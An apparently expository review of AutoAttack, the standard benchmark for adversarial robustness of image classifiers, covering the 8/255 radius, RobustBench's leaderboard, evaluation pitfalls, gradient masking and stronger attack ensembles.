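AutoAttack includes Square Attack for networks whose gradients mislead the other three attacks. One clear example is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer. A tiny change to the input can switch which values are kept, so the network's output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output even a short distance away. On this network, FAB broke no images, the two versions of APGD left 40.0% and 32.3% of images correctly classified, and Square Attack left 20.4%. When Square Attack breaks many images that the other attacks could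 not, it is a sign that the gradients may be misleading.

FAB and Square Attack, the last two attacks, may contribute almost nothing on networks without masked gradients. Melis and colleagues tested three such networks, all adversarially trained, at radius 8/255. FAB and Square Attack together broke at most 0.2% of the images after APGD, and random starting points changed the final results by at most 0.1 points. On a fourth network, which used k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5% in the basic configuration, while FAB added nothing.

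Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full set for when the evaluator suspects gradient masking. On the WideResNet, this would have cut the work from 6,683 passes per image to 1,440 with the same result. The shorter test suits repeated testing during development, though the evidence comes from four networks and 1,000 images. It is riskier for a new defence, because the evaluator has to judge beforehand whether the gradients are trustworthy, and many researchers whose defences were broken judged this wrongly.

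## How AutoAttack at radius 8/255 became the reference

Two robustness scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same dataset, radius and attack. For CIFAR-10, most researchers already used a radius of 8/255 when AutoAttack appeared in 2020, but each paper still chose its own attack.

### Where the radius comes from

The radius of 8/255 goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with changes of at most eight grey levels. They gave no reason for choosing 8. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect how similar two images look, and adopted the l-infinity ball because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice. They called finding better measures of visual similarity an important task for later research.

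They did mention an upper limit on the radius. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which would fool any classifier. A radius of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of this limit, so the argument rules out very large radii but leaves a wide range to choose from.

A public contest, the *cifar10 challenge*, helped to spread the 8/255 radius. Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their network by changing each pixel by at most 8.0 on the scale from 0 to 255. An entry from December 2017 lowered the network's accuracy to 47.04%, which Croce and Hein later listed as the published accuracy. The 45.8% in the original paper probably comes from a separate training run, since that network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and the released one has 87.14%.

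The released network and one trained with TRADES became the usual test cases for new attacks. Croce and colleagues noted that the best attack on the challenge's leaderboard was only 0.03 points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. This close agreement suggests that little attack error remains on this network, but it also makes the network less useful for comparing attacks. Croce and colleagues also suspected that some attacks had already overfitted to the two test cases.

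By 2020, 8/255 was the conventional radius. Croce and Hein collected 31 CIFAR-10 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The original papers had evaluated 25 of them at 8/255, three at 0.031 (about 7.9/255), and the other three at a clearly smaller radius.

The usual justification for 8/255 is that changes this small should not alter an image's true label, which is the reason Croce and colleagues give for the radii they took from the literature. This is an assumption about human perception, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested it with human viewers in 2024. Even if it holds, it only limits how large the radius can be. A radius of 4/255, which RobustBench uses for ImageNet, would also meet the condition. The strongest reason to use 8/255 today is that new results can be compared with old ones.

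### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, which always give the same output for the same input. Forty-three were trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l2 robustness, where the limit applies to the straight-line distance between images. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the rest with the published code. Some authors did not reply or had neither a network nor code to share, so the sample is incomplete.

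In 48 of the 49 cases, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. (The introduction to the AutoAttack paper mentions two exceptions, but the results contain only one.) The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks, 12 of them on CIFAR-10, and 30 points for eight.

Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, 16 had an accuracy under AutoAttack within 6 points of the published figure, typically about 3 points away. For the other nine, it was at least 11.5 points lower. One would expect a 3-point difference if the original attack was sound but somewhat weak. The larger differences suggest that the defences had disrupted the original attack. Individual figures call for some caution, because a few papers had tested on only part of the test set, and one of the nine networks was a retrained copy.

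Four of the 25 networks show how differently the attacks can behave:

- the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues;
- the weaker of two networks that Wang and Zhang trained with a faster variant of adversarial training;
- a network by Pang and colleagues with a new training loss and no adversarial training;
- the one exception, a network by Qin and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four attacks | Published |
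|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Qin and colleagues | 86.28% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other. This fits the 2017 conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. On Wang and Zhang's network, an evaluator using only cross-entropy APGD and Square Attack would have measured robust accuracies of 69.6% and 66.8% and concluded that the published 66.9% was right. Targeted APGD and FAB each lowered the figure to below 30%, and the four attacks together lowered it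 by more than another 2 points because they succeeded on different images.

Targeted APGD was the strongest single attack on 20 of the 25 networks. FAB was strongest on four, and the two tied on Pang and colleagues' network. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was strongest or tied for strongest on all nine networks.

Targeted APGD alone would have lowered the published robust accuracy for 45 of the 49 networks, FAB for 39, cross-entropy APGD for 21 and Square Attack for 17. So the choice of loss explains most of the improvement over the original evaluations, many of which had used PGD with the cross-entropy loss, an attack similar to cross-entropy APGD.

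In the exception, the two figures differ by 0.03 points, or three images if both refer to the full test set. Qin and colleagues had tested their own network with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 1,900 in AutoAttack. Their result shows that a careful evaluation was possible before AutoAttack, but it took much more computation.

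The new figures also changed the ranking, so the published accuracies had been misleading about which ideas worked. The two highest published accuracies among the 25 networks were 68.7%, for an unaccepted conference submission by Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, for Wang and Zhang's network. Under AutoAttack these networks came 17th and 22nd. Seven networks had a higher published accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network but a lower AutoAttack accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training with additional images, now ranked first at 59.53%.

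Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack, so in their view a defence with high AutoAttack accuracy merits closer examination. Many papers nevertheless came to report that accuracy as the final result.

### How RobustBench made it the standard

The re-evaluation covered only the defences that existed at the time, and new ones kept appearing. Croce therefore maintained a public AutoAttack leaderboard, and RobustBench began in 2020 as an extended copy of it. The version from late 2020 has 46 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The lowest entry is an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% AutoAttack accuracy.

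Researchers had tried to create a common benchmark before. The website robust-ml.org listed defences with their claimed robustness and relied on other researchers to attack them, but they did so too rarely to keep the site up to date. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, covered only defences that existed by their deadlines. The DEEPSEC benchmark ran many attacks but averaged their results instead of reporting the worst case.

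RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack as a baseline and adds results from other attacks when someone supplies them. It excludes some kinds of defence for which no standard attack is reliable. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted network, so they need its checkpoint (the file of trained weights), which the designers may share privately. If the designers have already run AutoAttack, the maintainers can temporarily accept an entry without a checkpoint, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

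With the designers' permission, the maintainers also put checkpoints into a public collection, the Model Zoo. Anyone can load one of these networks with two lines of code and repeat the evaluation. In 2021 the collection already held 39 networks for CIFAR-10 at l-infinity, so researchers developing a new attack no longer had to test it on just two.

The late-2020 page had a single column for robust accuracy. If a network's designers had found a lower figure than AutoAttack, the page showed theirs, with a note. For a network by Gowal and colleagues, it showed 65.87% instead of AutoAttack's 65.88%. The later leaderboard has separate columns for AutoAttack accuracy and for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest result of any valid evaluation. The best known figure is a tighter upper bound and so a better estimate, but AutoAttack accuracy is better for comparing networks under equal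 conditions, because researchers have tried more additional attacks on some networks than on others.

The two columns usually differ by at most a few hundredths of a point, but the gap can be much larger. The network with k-Winners-Take-All had an AutoAttack accuracy of 18.50%, which Croce and colleagues lowered to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts. They have said that they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without tunable settings did consistently better with a similar amount of computation.

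The leaderboard has no column for certified accuracy. Croce and colleagues give two reasons. Certified lower bounds often lie far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification, and the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. The first reason applies to most of the leaderboard, where ordinary adversarial training dominates. But the two bounds can be close when a network is trained for certification. An MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained this way had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

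Croce and colleagues do accept networks with certificates, but the leaderboard ranks them by their attack results like all the others.

### The record from 2017 to 2024

After Carmon and colleagues, the highest scores came from groups led by Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Peng, Bartoldson and Amini. The table shows the main steps.

| Year | Group | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
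| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 89.69% | Additional unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.88% | 91.10% | Much larger network, improved training |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.58% | 92.23% | Mixing parts of training images |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images |
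| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 93.27% | Redesigned network layers |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | Larger network, sized with scaling laws |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | 93.60% | Change to a network after training |

The table leaves out one score, the 71.28% AutoAttack accuracy of a 2021 network by Kang and colleagues. That score would have put the network first until 2024, but the best known estimate of its robust accuracy is 64.20%.

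Successive records usually differ in several ways at once, so readers cannot tell from the table alone how much each difference contributed. Comparing networks of the same design helps. Nearly all the networks are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. A WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic version.

Additional data had the largest effect. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs, and its best known accuracy was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. Without the photographs, it scored lower than Carmon and colleagues' much smaller network, which was trained with them. Network size mattered less, since Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with the extra photographs, about 3 points below their larger network. It also beat Carmon and colleagues' network of the same size by 3 points,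 which must come from other improvements in training.

Researchers later replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produces new images in the same style, and the classifier trains on these too. At first this worked less well than using real photographs. On a WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues obtained 64.20% with a million synthetic images and 66.56% with real ones. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images in 2021. Wang and colleagues then reached 70.69% on the same type of network with 50 million images from a newer generative model. The quality of the images seems to have mattered more than their number, although the training methods may also have differed.

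The later gains were smaller. Peng and colleagues added 0.4 points by redesigning the layers. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a WideResNet-82-8 and 73.71% with a larger WideResNet-94-16.

The last step in the table is the least certain. Amini and colleagues' method, MeanSparse, modifies a trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself, so that small disturbances affect later layers less. The matching architecture and almost identical clean accuracy suggest that they applied it to Bartoldson and colleagues' larger network. MeanSparse raised the record AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points, to 75.28%.

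But in the list of models published with their software, Croce and colleagues give MeanSparse only 73.10% and rank it second, behind Bartoldson and colleagues. For other networks whose two leaderboard columns differ, they list the best known accuracy, so the lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, although they do not name one. A second MeanSparse network also scores lower, at 68.94% compared with 71.07% for Peng and colleagues' network of the same design. If these are the best known accuracies, MeanSparse no longer has a measured gain on either network, and the highest score is 73.71%.

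All the networks in the table from 2019 onwards are in the Model Zoo, so anyone can run the same attacks on the same weights and should get the same AutoAttack accuracy, apart from small random variation. This is strong verification of that accuracy, but it doesn't cover attacks outside AutoAttack. The two figures for MeanSparse show how much such attacks can matter at the top of the ranking.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse still ranked first, at 75.28%. (Some figure captions give a maximum of 64%, which contradicts the text and the leaderboard.) The networks averaged 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.49% on clean images. The ten most robust averaged 93.65% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. All 98 networks date from 2024 or earlier, so the analysis omits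 any later defence published without a submission to RobustBench.

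## Running and reporting an AutoAttack evaluation

The AutoAttack code runs on almost any image classifier and always returns a score. Whether readers can compare that score with those on the RobustBench leaderboard depends on the type of network, how the evaluator connects it to the code, the settings, and the test images.

### Check that the network qualifies

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that satisfy three rules. Croce and colleagues adopted these rules to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust.

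- The gradient of the output with respect to the input must not be zero in general. Thermometer encoding breaks this rule. Without a gradient, APGD and FAB have no direction to follow, and attacks that need none, such as Square Attack, are generally weaker. Someone would have to adapt the smooth approximation that broke thermometer encoding to each new defence, so it is hard to standardise.
- The forward pass must be deterministic. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, which weakens every attack. It also changes what robust accuracy means, since the network may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
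- The forward pass must not contain an optimisation loop. Defense-GAN, for example, runs gradient descent to find the closest image that a generative model can produce, and then classifies that image instead. An attacker who wants the gradient has to differentiate through the whole inner search, which is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Two of the rules are easy to test. The evaluator can compute the gradient for a batch of images and count the zeros, and can run the same batch twice and compare the logits. The AutoAttack code also prints a warning if a network appears to break a rule.

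The rules exclude some legitimate research. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, that some certificates depend on it, and that the rules may discourage work on the excluded kinds of defence. They say they will relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. If a deterministic network breaks a rule, its AutoAttack accuracy is still a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy, but the bound may be far too high, and the network needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

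### Connect the network correctly

AutoAttack assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and it clips every image it produces to that range. Most networks expect normalised images, in which the average has been subtracted from each colour value and the result divided by the standard deviation. The normalisation must therefore be the first layer of the network that AutoAttack receives. If the evaluator normalises the images beforehand, a change of 8/255 to a normalised value corresponds to only about 2 grey levels in the original image, because the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is about 0.25. Clipping to between 0 and 1 also alters many pixels by far more than the radius, because normalised values range from about −2 to 2. The resulting score may be too high or too low.

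The network must output logits, not probabilities. For the earlier logits (500, 300, 100, 0), the untargeted DLR loss is −0.5 and has a useful gradient. If the network ends with a softmax layer, which turns logits into probabilities, its output for these logits rounds to exactly (1, 0, 0, 0) in single precision. DLR is then −1 with a gradient of zero, so APGD and FAB cannot make progress. Square Attack also fails, because the margin stays at 1 after almost any small change. Clean accuracy stays the same, so the mistake is easy to miss. Half precision, which some researchers use to save time, causes this rounding at smaller gaps between logits, so single precision is safer.

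Finally, the network must be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, which breaks the rule against randomness. Batch normalisation also rescales each image using averages over its batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The batches change during the evaluation because AutoAttack continues only with the images that the network still classifies correctly.

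A good final check is to compute the clean accuracy and compare it with the published figure. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues found differences of up to 0.16 points between PyTorch versions, probably because the versions resize images differently. They noticed no such problem on other datasets, so a clear discrepancy on CIFAR-10 probably means there is an error in the set-up.

### Run the standard version on all 10,000 images

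The evaluation itself takes three lines of Python:

```python
from autoattack import AutoAttack
adversary = AutoAttack(model, norm='Linf', eps=8/255, version='standard', seed=0)
x_adv = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(x_test, y_test)
```

Here `x_test` and `y_test` hold the whole test set and its labels. The evaluator should always set the radius, `eps`, explicitly, because the default is 0.3 in a copy of the code on Hugging Face. That value is common for MNIST, but it equals 76.5 grey levels, and a CIFAR-10 network would probably score close to zero at that radius.

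The code prints the accuracy after each attack. At the end, it prints the largest change it made to any pixel value, which should be 0.03137 at a radius of 8/255, and the range of pixel values, which should lie between 0 and 1. A larger change or a wider range points to a mistake in the inputs. Saving the altered images is useful because anyone can then confirm the successful attacks with one forward pass per image. They should be saved as floating-point numbers, since rounding to whole grey levels can undo a misclassification.

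The code's documentation describes three preset versions:

| Version | What it runs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| `standard` | APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on targeted DLR, targeted FAB, Square Attack | For the score that papers and RobustBench report |
| `plus` | The same attacks, with five restarts for APGD on cross-entropy, plus untargeted APGD on DLR and untargeted FAB with five restarts each | For a more expensive check |
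| `rand` | APGD on cross-entropy and on untargeted DLR, with each gradient averaged over 20 passes | For networks with random components |

Because `plus` contains every attack in `standard`, it should give the same score or a lower one, apart from small random variation. A paper that uses `plus` should report both scores, since the leaderboard uses `standard`.

A fourth setting, `custom`, lets the user choose the attacks. The code stops with an error if someone lists particular attacks without selecting `custom`, which makes it harder to leave one out by accident. But two papers that both report using `standard` could still have run different numbers of APGD iterations, because the modified copy on Hugging Face lets users change that number while selecting `standard`.

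The standard version has also changed, so a paper should state which copy of the code it used, and the date or commit. In August 2020 Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted forms of FAB and of APGD on DLR with targeted ones, which usually leave a lower accuracy, so scores from before that date come from a different test. The main repository last changed in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

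### Networks with random components

In a randomised network, the gradient at a given image differs from one run to the next. AutoAttack's `rand` version averages 20 gradients before every step:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\nabla_x L\big(f_{\omega_k}(x),y\big),$$

where ω_k stands for the random choices in run k. If the runs are independent, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. It also makes each gradient 20 times as expensive. Athalye and colleagues called this technique expectation over transformation.

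When Croce and Hein tested several randomised CIFAR-10 defences in 2020, they ran APGD on both losses, averaging gradients where needed. They changed Square Attack to accept a random patch only if it reduced the average loss over 20 passes, and limited the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. They left FAB out of the combined score because it produces images very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the misclassification. They then classified each altered image five times, kept the one that fooled the network most often, and reported the average accuracy.

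The results are for radius 8/255. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs them before classifying the image. JEM is a classifier that is also a generative model, and the number after its name is how many random refinement steps it applies to the image before classifying it.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Accuracy in the 2020 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of noisy networks (Wang and colleagues, 2019) | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% |
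| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net without adversarial training | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |

The largest drop, from 47.6% to 9.92% for JEM-10, came from images made to fool JEM-0, not from averaging gradients. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0, in which randomness has little effect, with ordinary gradients and five restarts, then tested the same altered images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. The images worked almost as well on those models, so the refinement steps had added very little real robustness. A direct attack on JEM-10 might have lowered its score further. The published JEM figures are approximate, because Croce and Hein had to extrapolate them from other radii. The ME-Net results come from only 1,000 images.

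Cross-entropy was the more effective loss for APGD on all these randomized networks, unlike on most deterministic ones. Croce and Hein's explanation is that cross-entropy keeps reducing the network's confidence in the correct class even after the image is misclassified. The image is then more likely to stay misclassified when the random choices change.

The public code does not repeat the classification in this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *AutoAttackFix*, point out that it uses a single run of the network to determine whether an attack has succeeded. One unlucky run can mark an image as broken even if the network usually classifies it correctly, and later attacks then skip that image. Liu and colleagues changed how the code selects images as part of their work on defences that clean up images with a random diffusion process. Anyone who uses the `rand` version should at least classify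 the final images several times and report the mean and standard deviation.

### Running time and random variation

Croce and colleagues ran the standard evaluation on a WideResNet-28-10 by Gowal and colleagues, which took 11.8 hours for the 10,000 test images on a single V100 graphics card. The time depends on the size of the network and on how many images survive the attacks. In tests by Melis and colleagues, a small PreActResNet-18 took less than a quarter as long as a WideResNet-28-10, and a large vision transformer took about two and a half times as long as the WideResNet. Running only the two APGD attacks on Melis and colleagues' WideResNet took 23% of the full running time.

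AutoAttack starts from random points, and Square Attack makes random changes throughout, so two evaluations of the same network can give slightly different scores. Croce and colleagues evaluated the WideResNet with four random seeds. The mean score was 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or fewer than two images. One seed is therefore enough for a network of this kind. The attack error could still be large, however, because all four evaluations used the same methods and may have missed the same images.

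### Sampling error

An AutoAttack score describes 10,000 particular photographs. If readers want to know how the network would perform on other photographs of the same kind, they should treat the test set as a random sample. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000), or 0.43 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±0.85 points. It widens to ±2.7 points on 1,000 images and ±12 points on 50.

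The tutorial that Croce and colleagues publish with their software shows the problem with very small samples. It runs two APGD attacks on just 50 images, to keep the demonstration quick, and reports 52% robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues' network. The full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images gives 59.53%. The weaker test gave the lower score only because its 50 images were harder than average.

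The interval accounts only for the choice of images. It excludes attack error, which always makes the score too high, and variation between training runs of the same design.

Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest. Some photographs are hard for every network and others are easy for all of them, so they do not affect the difference between two scores. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. Let b be the number that survive only on network A and c the number that survive only on network B. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

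$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose network A scores 75% and network B 74% on the full test set, with b = 300 images that only A classifies correctly under attack and c = 200 that only B does. The difference is 1 point, with a 95% interval of ±0.44 points, so A is very likely better. If the networks had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the interval would be ±1.2 points and the same difference would be inconclusive.

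The calculation requires the result for every image, and most papers publish only the total. In 2023, for example, Peng and colleagues beat the previous record by 0.38 points, or 38 images. That lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 376 images, and the number of disagreements cannot be calculated from the two scores alone.

### Common departures from the protocol

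Some papers use a radius of 0.031, which is 7.905/255, or about 1% smaller than 8/255. The effect on the score is small but not always negligible. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 87.14% to 44.04% as the radius grows from zero to eight grey levels, an average of 5.4 points per level. If the fall is roughly even, reducing the radius by 0.095 levels raises the score by about half a point, which is more than the lead in the previous example.

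Testing on a subset saves the most time, but it can move the score in either direction. For a network that scores near 75%, a random subset of 1,000 images gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 points around the score on the full test set. This is slightly narrower than the 2.7 points above because the subset contains a tenth of the full test set. If a subset is unavoidable, other researchers need to know exactly which images it contains. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues test on 5,000 fixed images and publish the list.

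Leaving out attacks can only raise the score, but the size of the effect varies greatly between networks. The table compares APGD on cross-entropy alone with the full AutoAttack, for three adversarially trained networks that Croce and Hein tested:

| Network | APGD on cross-entropy only | All four attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.53% | 2.21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 53.42% | 3.58 |
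| Pang and colleagues | 57.07% | 43.48% | 13.59 |

The networks of Rice and Pang appear equally robust under the single attack, but their AutoAttack scores differ by 10 points. Subtracting a fixed amount from single-attack scores therefore can't correct for the missing attacks. Dropping only FAB and Square Attack usually changes the score much less, except on networks with masked gradients, such as k-Winners-Take-All networks.

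Reducing the number of steps also tends to raise the score. APGD scales its schedule to the number of steps, so with 40 iterations it first checks its step size after 9 iterations instead of 22. It therefore spends fewer iterations both exploring the ball with long steps and refining the result.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) combines three of these departures to fit the evaluation onto one graphics card. It uses a fixed 25% of the test images, runs 40 steps instead of 100, and omits FAB. Wang took the last two changes from Bartoldson and colleagues' published code, and estimates that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

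The scores of the four existing CIFAR-10 networks in the paper differ from those on Croce and colleagues' published list by 0.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 points, which fits that estimate. But using a random quarter of the test set can by itself shift a score near 75% by about 1.5 points in either direction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shorter attack.

Wang's method replaces the last layer of these networks and raises the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network from 74.1% to 76.4%. Both figures come from the same 2,500 images, which makes the comparison fairer. But the 76.4% is not a standard AutoAttack accuracy, so it should not be compared with the 73.71% that RobustBench lists for the original network. The new layer's predictions depend on the other images in the batch and can change abruptly, and Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would overstate its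 robustness. Wang therefore tests the modified networks with a specially designed attack.

### What to report

Other researchers can compare a score with their own, and repeat the evaluation, if the paper states the following:

- the dataset, the number of test images and, for a subset, exactly which ones;
- the type of distance and the exact radius, written as 8/255 and not rounded to 0.03;
- the architecture, any additional training data and where to find the checkpoint;
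- the clean accuracy on the same images;
- the version of AutoAttack (`standard`, `plus`, `rand` or `custom`), the source and date of the code, and every setting that differs from the default;
- the random seed, the software versions and the numerical precision;
- the accuracy after each of the four attacks, and any warnings the code printed;
- the outcome for each image, so that others can make paired comparisons;
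- for a randomised network, the number of gradients averaged per step, the number of times the network classified the final images, and the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy;
- any lower accuracy that another attack achieved, in a separate column from the AutoAttack score.

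## When AutoAttack overstates robustness, and what to run next

AutoAttack's four attacks can all fail on the same image. This seems to be rare on ordinary adversarially trained networks, since stronger attacks have usually lowered the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the score has been more than ten points too high on defences that disrupt gradients.

### The built-in warning

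The AutoAttack code prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Gradient-based attacks use more information than Square Attack, so running it after them should normally cause few additional misclassifications. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one network on which it caused many.

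That network uses k-Winners-Take-All, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019). The method keeps a fixed share γ of each layer's values.

Suppose a layer has the outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) and γ is 0.5. The function passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If an attacker raises the third output by 0.02, the function passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0) instead, so two values jump by about 0.5. The gradient does not reflect this jump, because it describes only changes too small to alter which outputs are kept.

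Xiao, Zhong and Zheng reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their network at a radius of 0.031. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%. Croce and Hein had earlier measured 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, using ten restarts of 10,000 queries. AutoAttack had exposed most of the original overestimate, but its own score was still at least 11 points too high.

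Tramèr and colleagues studied another network with this activation function, a ResNet-18 with γ = 0.1, at radius 8/255. They ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 and saw the loss fluctuate wildly. The attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they moved an image along a random direction, the loss stayed nearly constant, then jumped to a new level and stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient is valid on only one of these narrow plateaus.

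Their solution was to average the slope over a wider region. At each step they drew random displacements δ with a standard deviation of 8/255, used each one in both directions, and moved the image according to

$$g(x)\ \propto\ \sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,y)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j,y)\big],\qquad M=20{,}000.$$

Over 100 steps, this is two million gradients per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack computes. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version, and from 13.1% to 0% for the version without adversarial training. The 7.40% on the other network may therefore also be well above its true robust accuracy, although the two networks have different architectures.

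The warning is useful, but it can appear even when the score is nearly right. On the MNIST network with 93.32% certified accuracy, the best single gradient attack left 94.88% accuracy and all four attacks together left 93.96%, so Square Attack probably succeeded on enough images to trigger the warning. But the network's true robust accuracy can't be below the certified 93.32%, so the AutoAttack score is at most 0.64 points too high.

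The warning can also fail to appear when the score is badly wrong, because a defence may disrupt Square Attack too, as randomness does. In the 2020 test of randomised defences, an ensemble of noisy networks kept 78.6% accuracy under Square Attack but 48.8% under APGD on the cross-entropy loss. An evaluator who drops Square Attack to save time won't get the warning.

### How large the error is on ordinary networks

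For adversarially trained networks without unusual components, the best evidence comes from running more attacks on the same weights. Gowal's and Rebuffi's groups combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) instead uses an algorithm to choose the attacks.

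Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty list E. Let Q(E) be the share of images that at least one attack in the list breaks. In each round the algorithm adds the attack A and the number of steps t that give the largest gain per step:

$$\max_{A,\,t}\ \frac{Q(E\oplus(A,t))-Q(E)}{t}.$$

The procedure stops adding attacks when no addition helps or when the list would exceed 1,000 steps in total. For l-infinity perturbations, it could choose from five attacks: APGD on the cross-entropy loss, APGD on the DLR loss, FAB, MultiTargeted and an attack on the CW loss. Liu and his co-authors built the list using 5,000 training images and a network that ranked only 49th on the RobustBench leaderboard, then ran it unchanged on much stronger networks.

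The top three CIFAR-10 networks at the time gave these results at radius 8/255:

| Network | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with MultiTargeted | AutoAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, extra photographs | 66.58% | 66.56% | 66.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra photographs | 65.88% | 65.87% | 65.83% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, synthetic images | 64.64% | 64.58% | 64.58% |

On the top nine networks, AutoAE measured accuracies lower than AutoAttack's by 0.05 points on average and 0.09 at most, and the ranking stayed the same. Some of the smallest differences may be chance, since another network's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.016 points when only the random seed changed. Across 45 networks, including some tested on other datasets or against l2 perturbations, AutoAE set a new lowest accuracy for 29. This count overstates the improvement, because fooling a network on one more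 image is enough to set a record.

AutoAE achieved this with at most 1,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack uses 1,900. AutoAttack is therefore not the most efficient combination of attacks for these networks, but a better one barely changes the result. Qin and colleagues' PGD attack, which uses much more computation, had also come within 0.03 points of AutoAttack.

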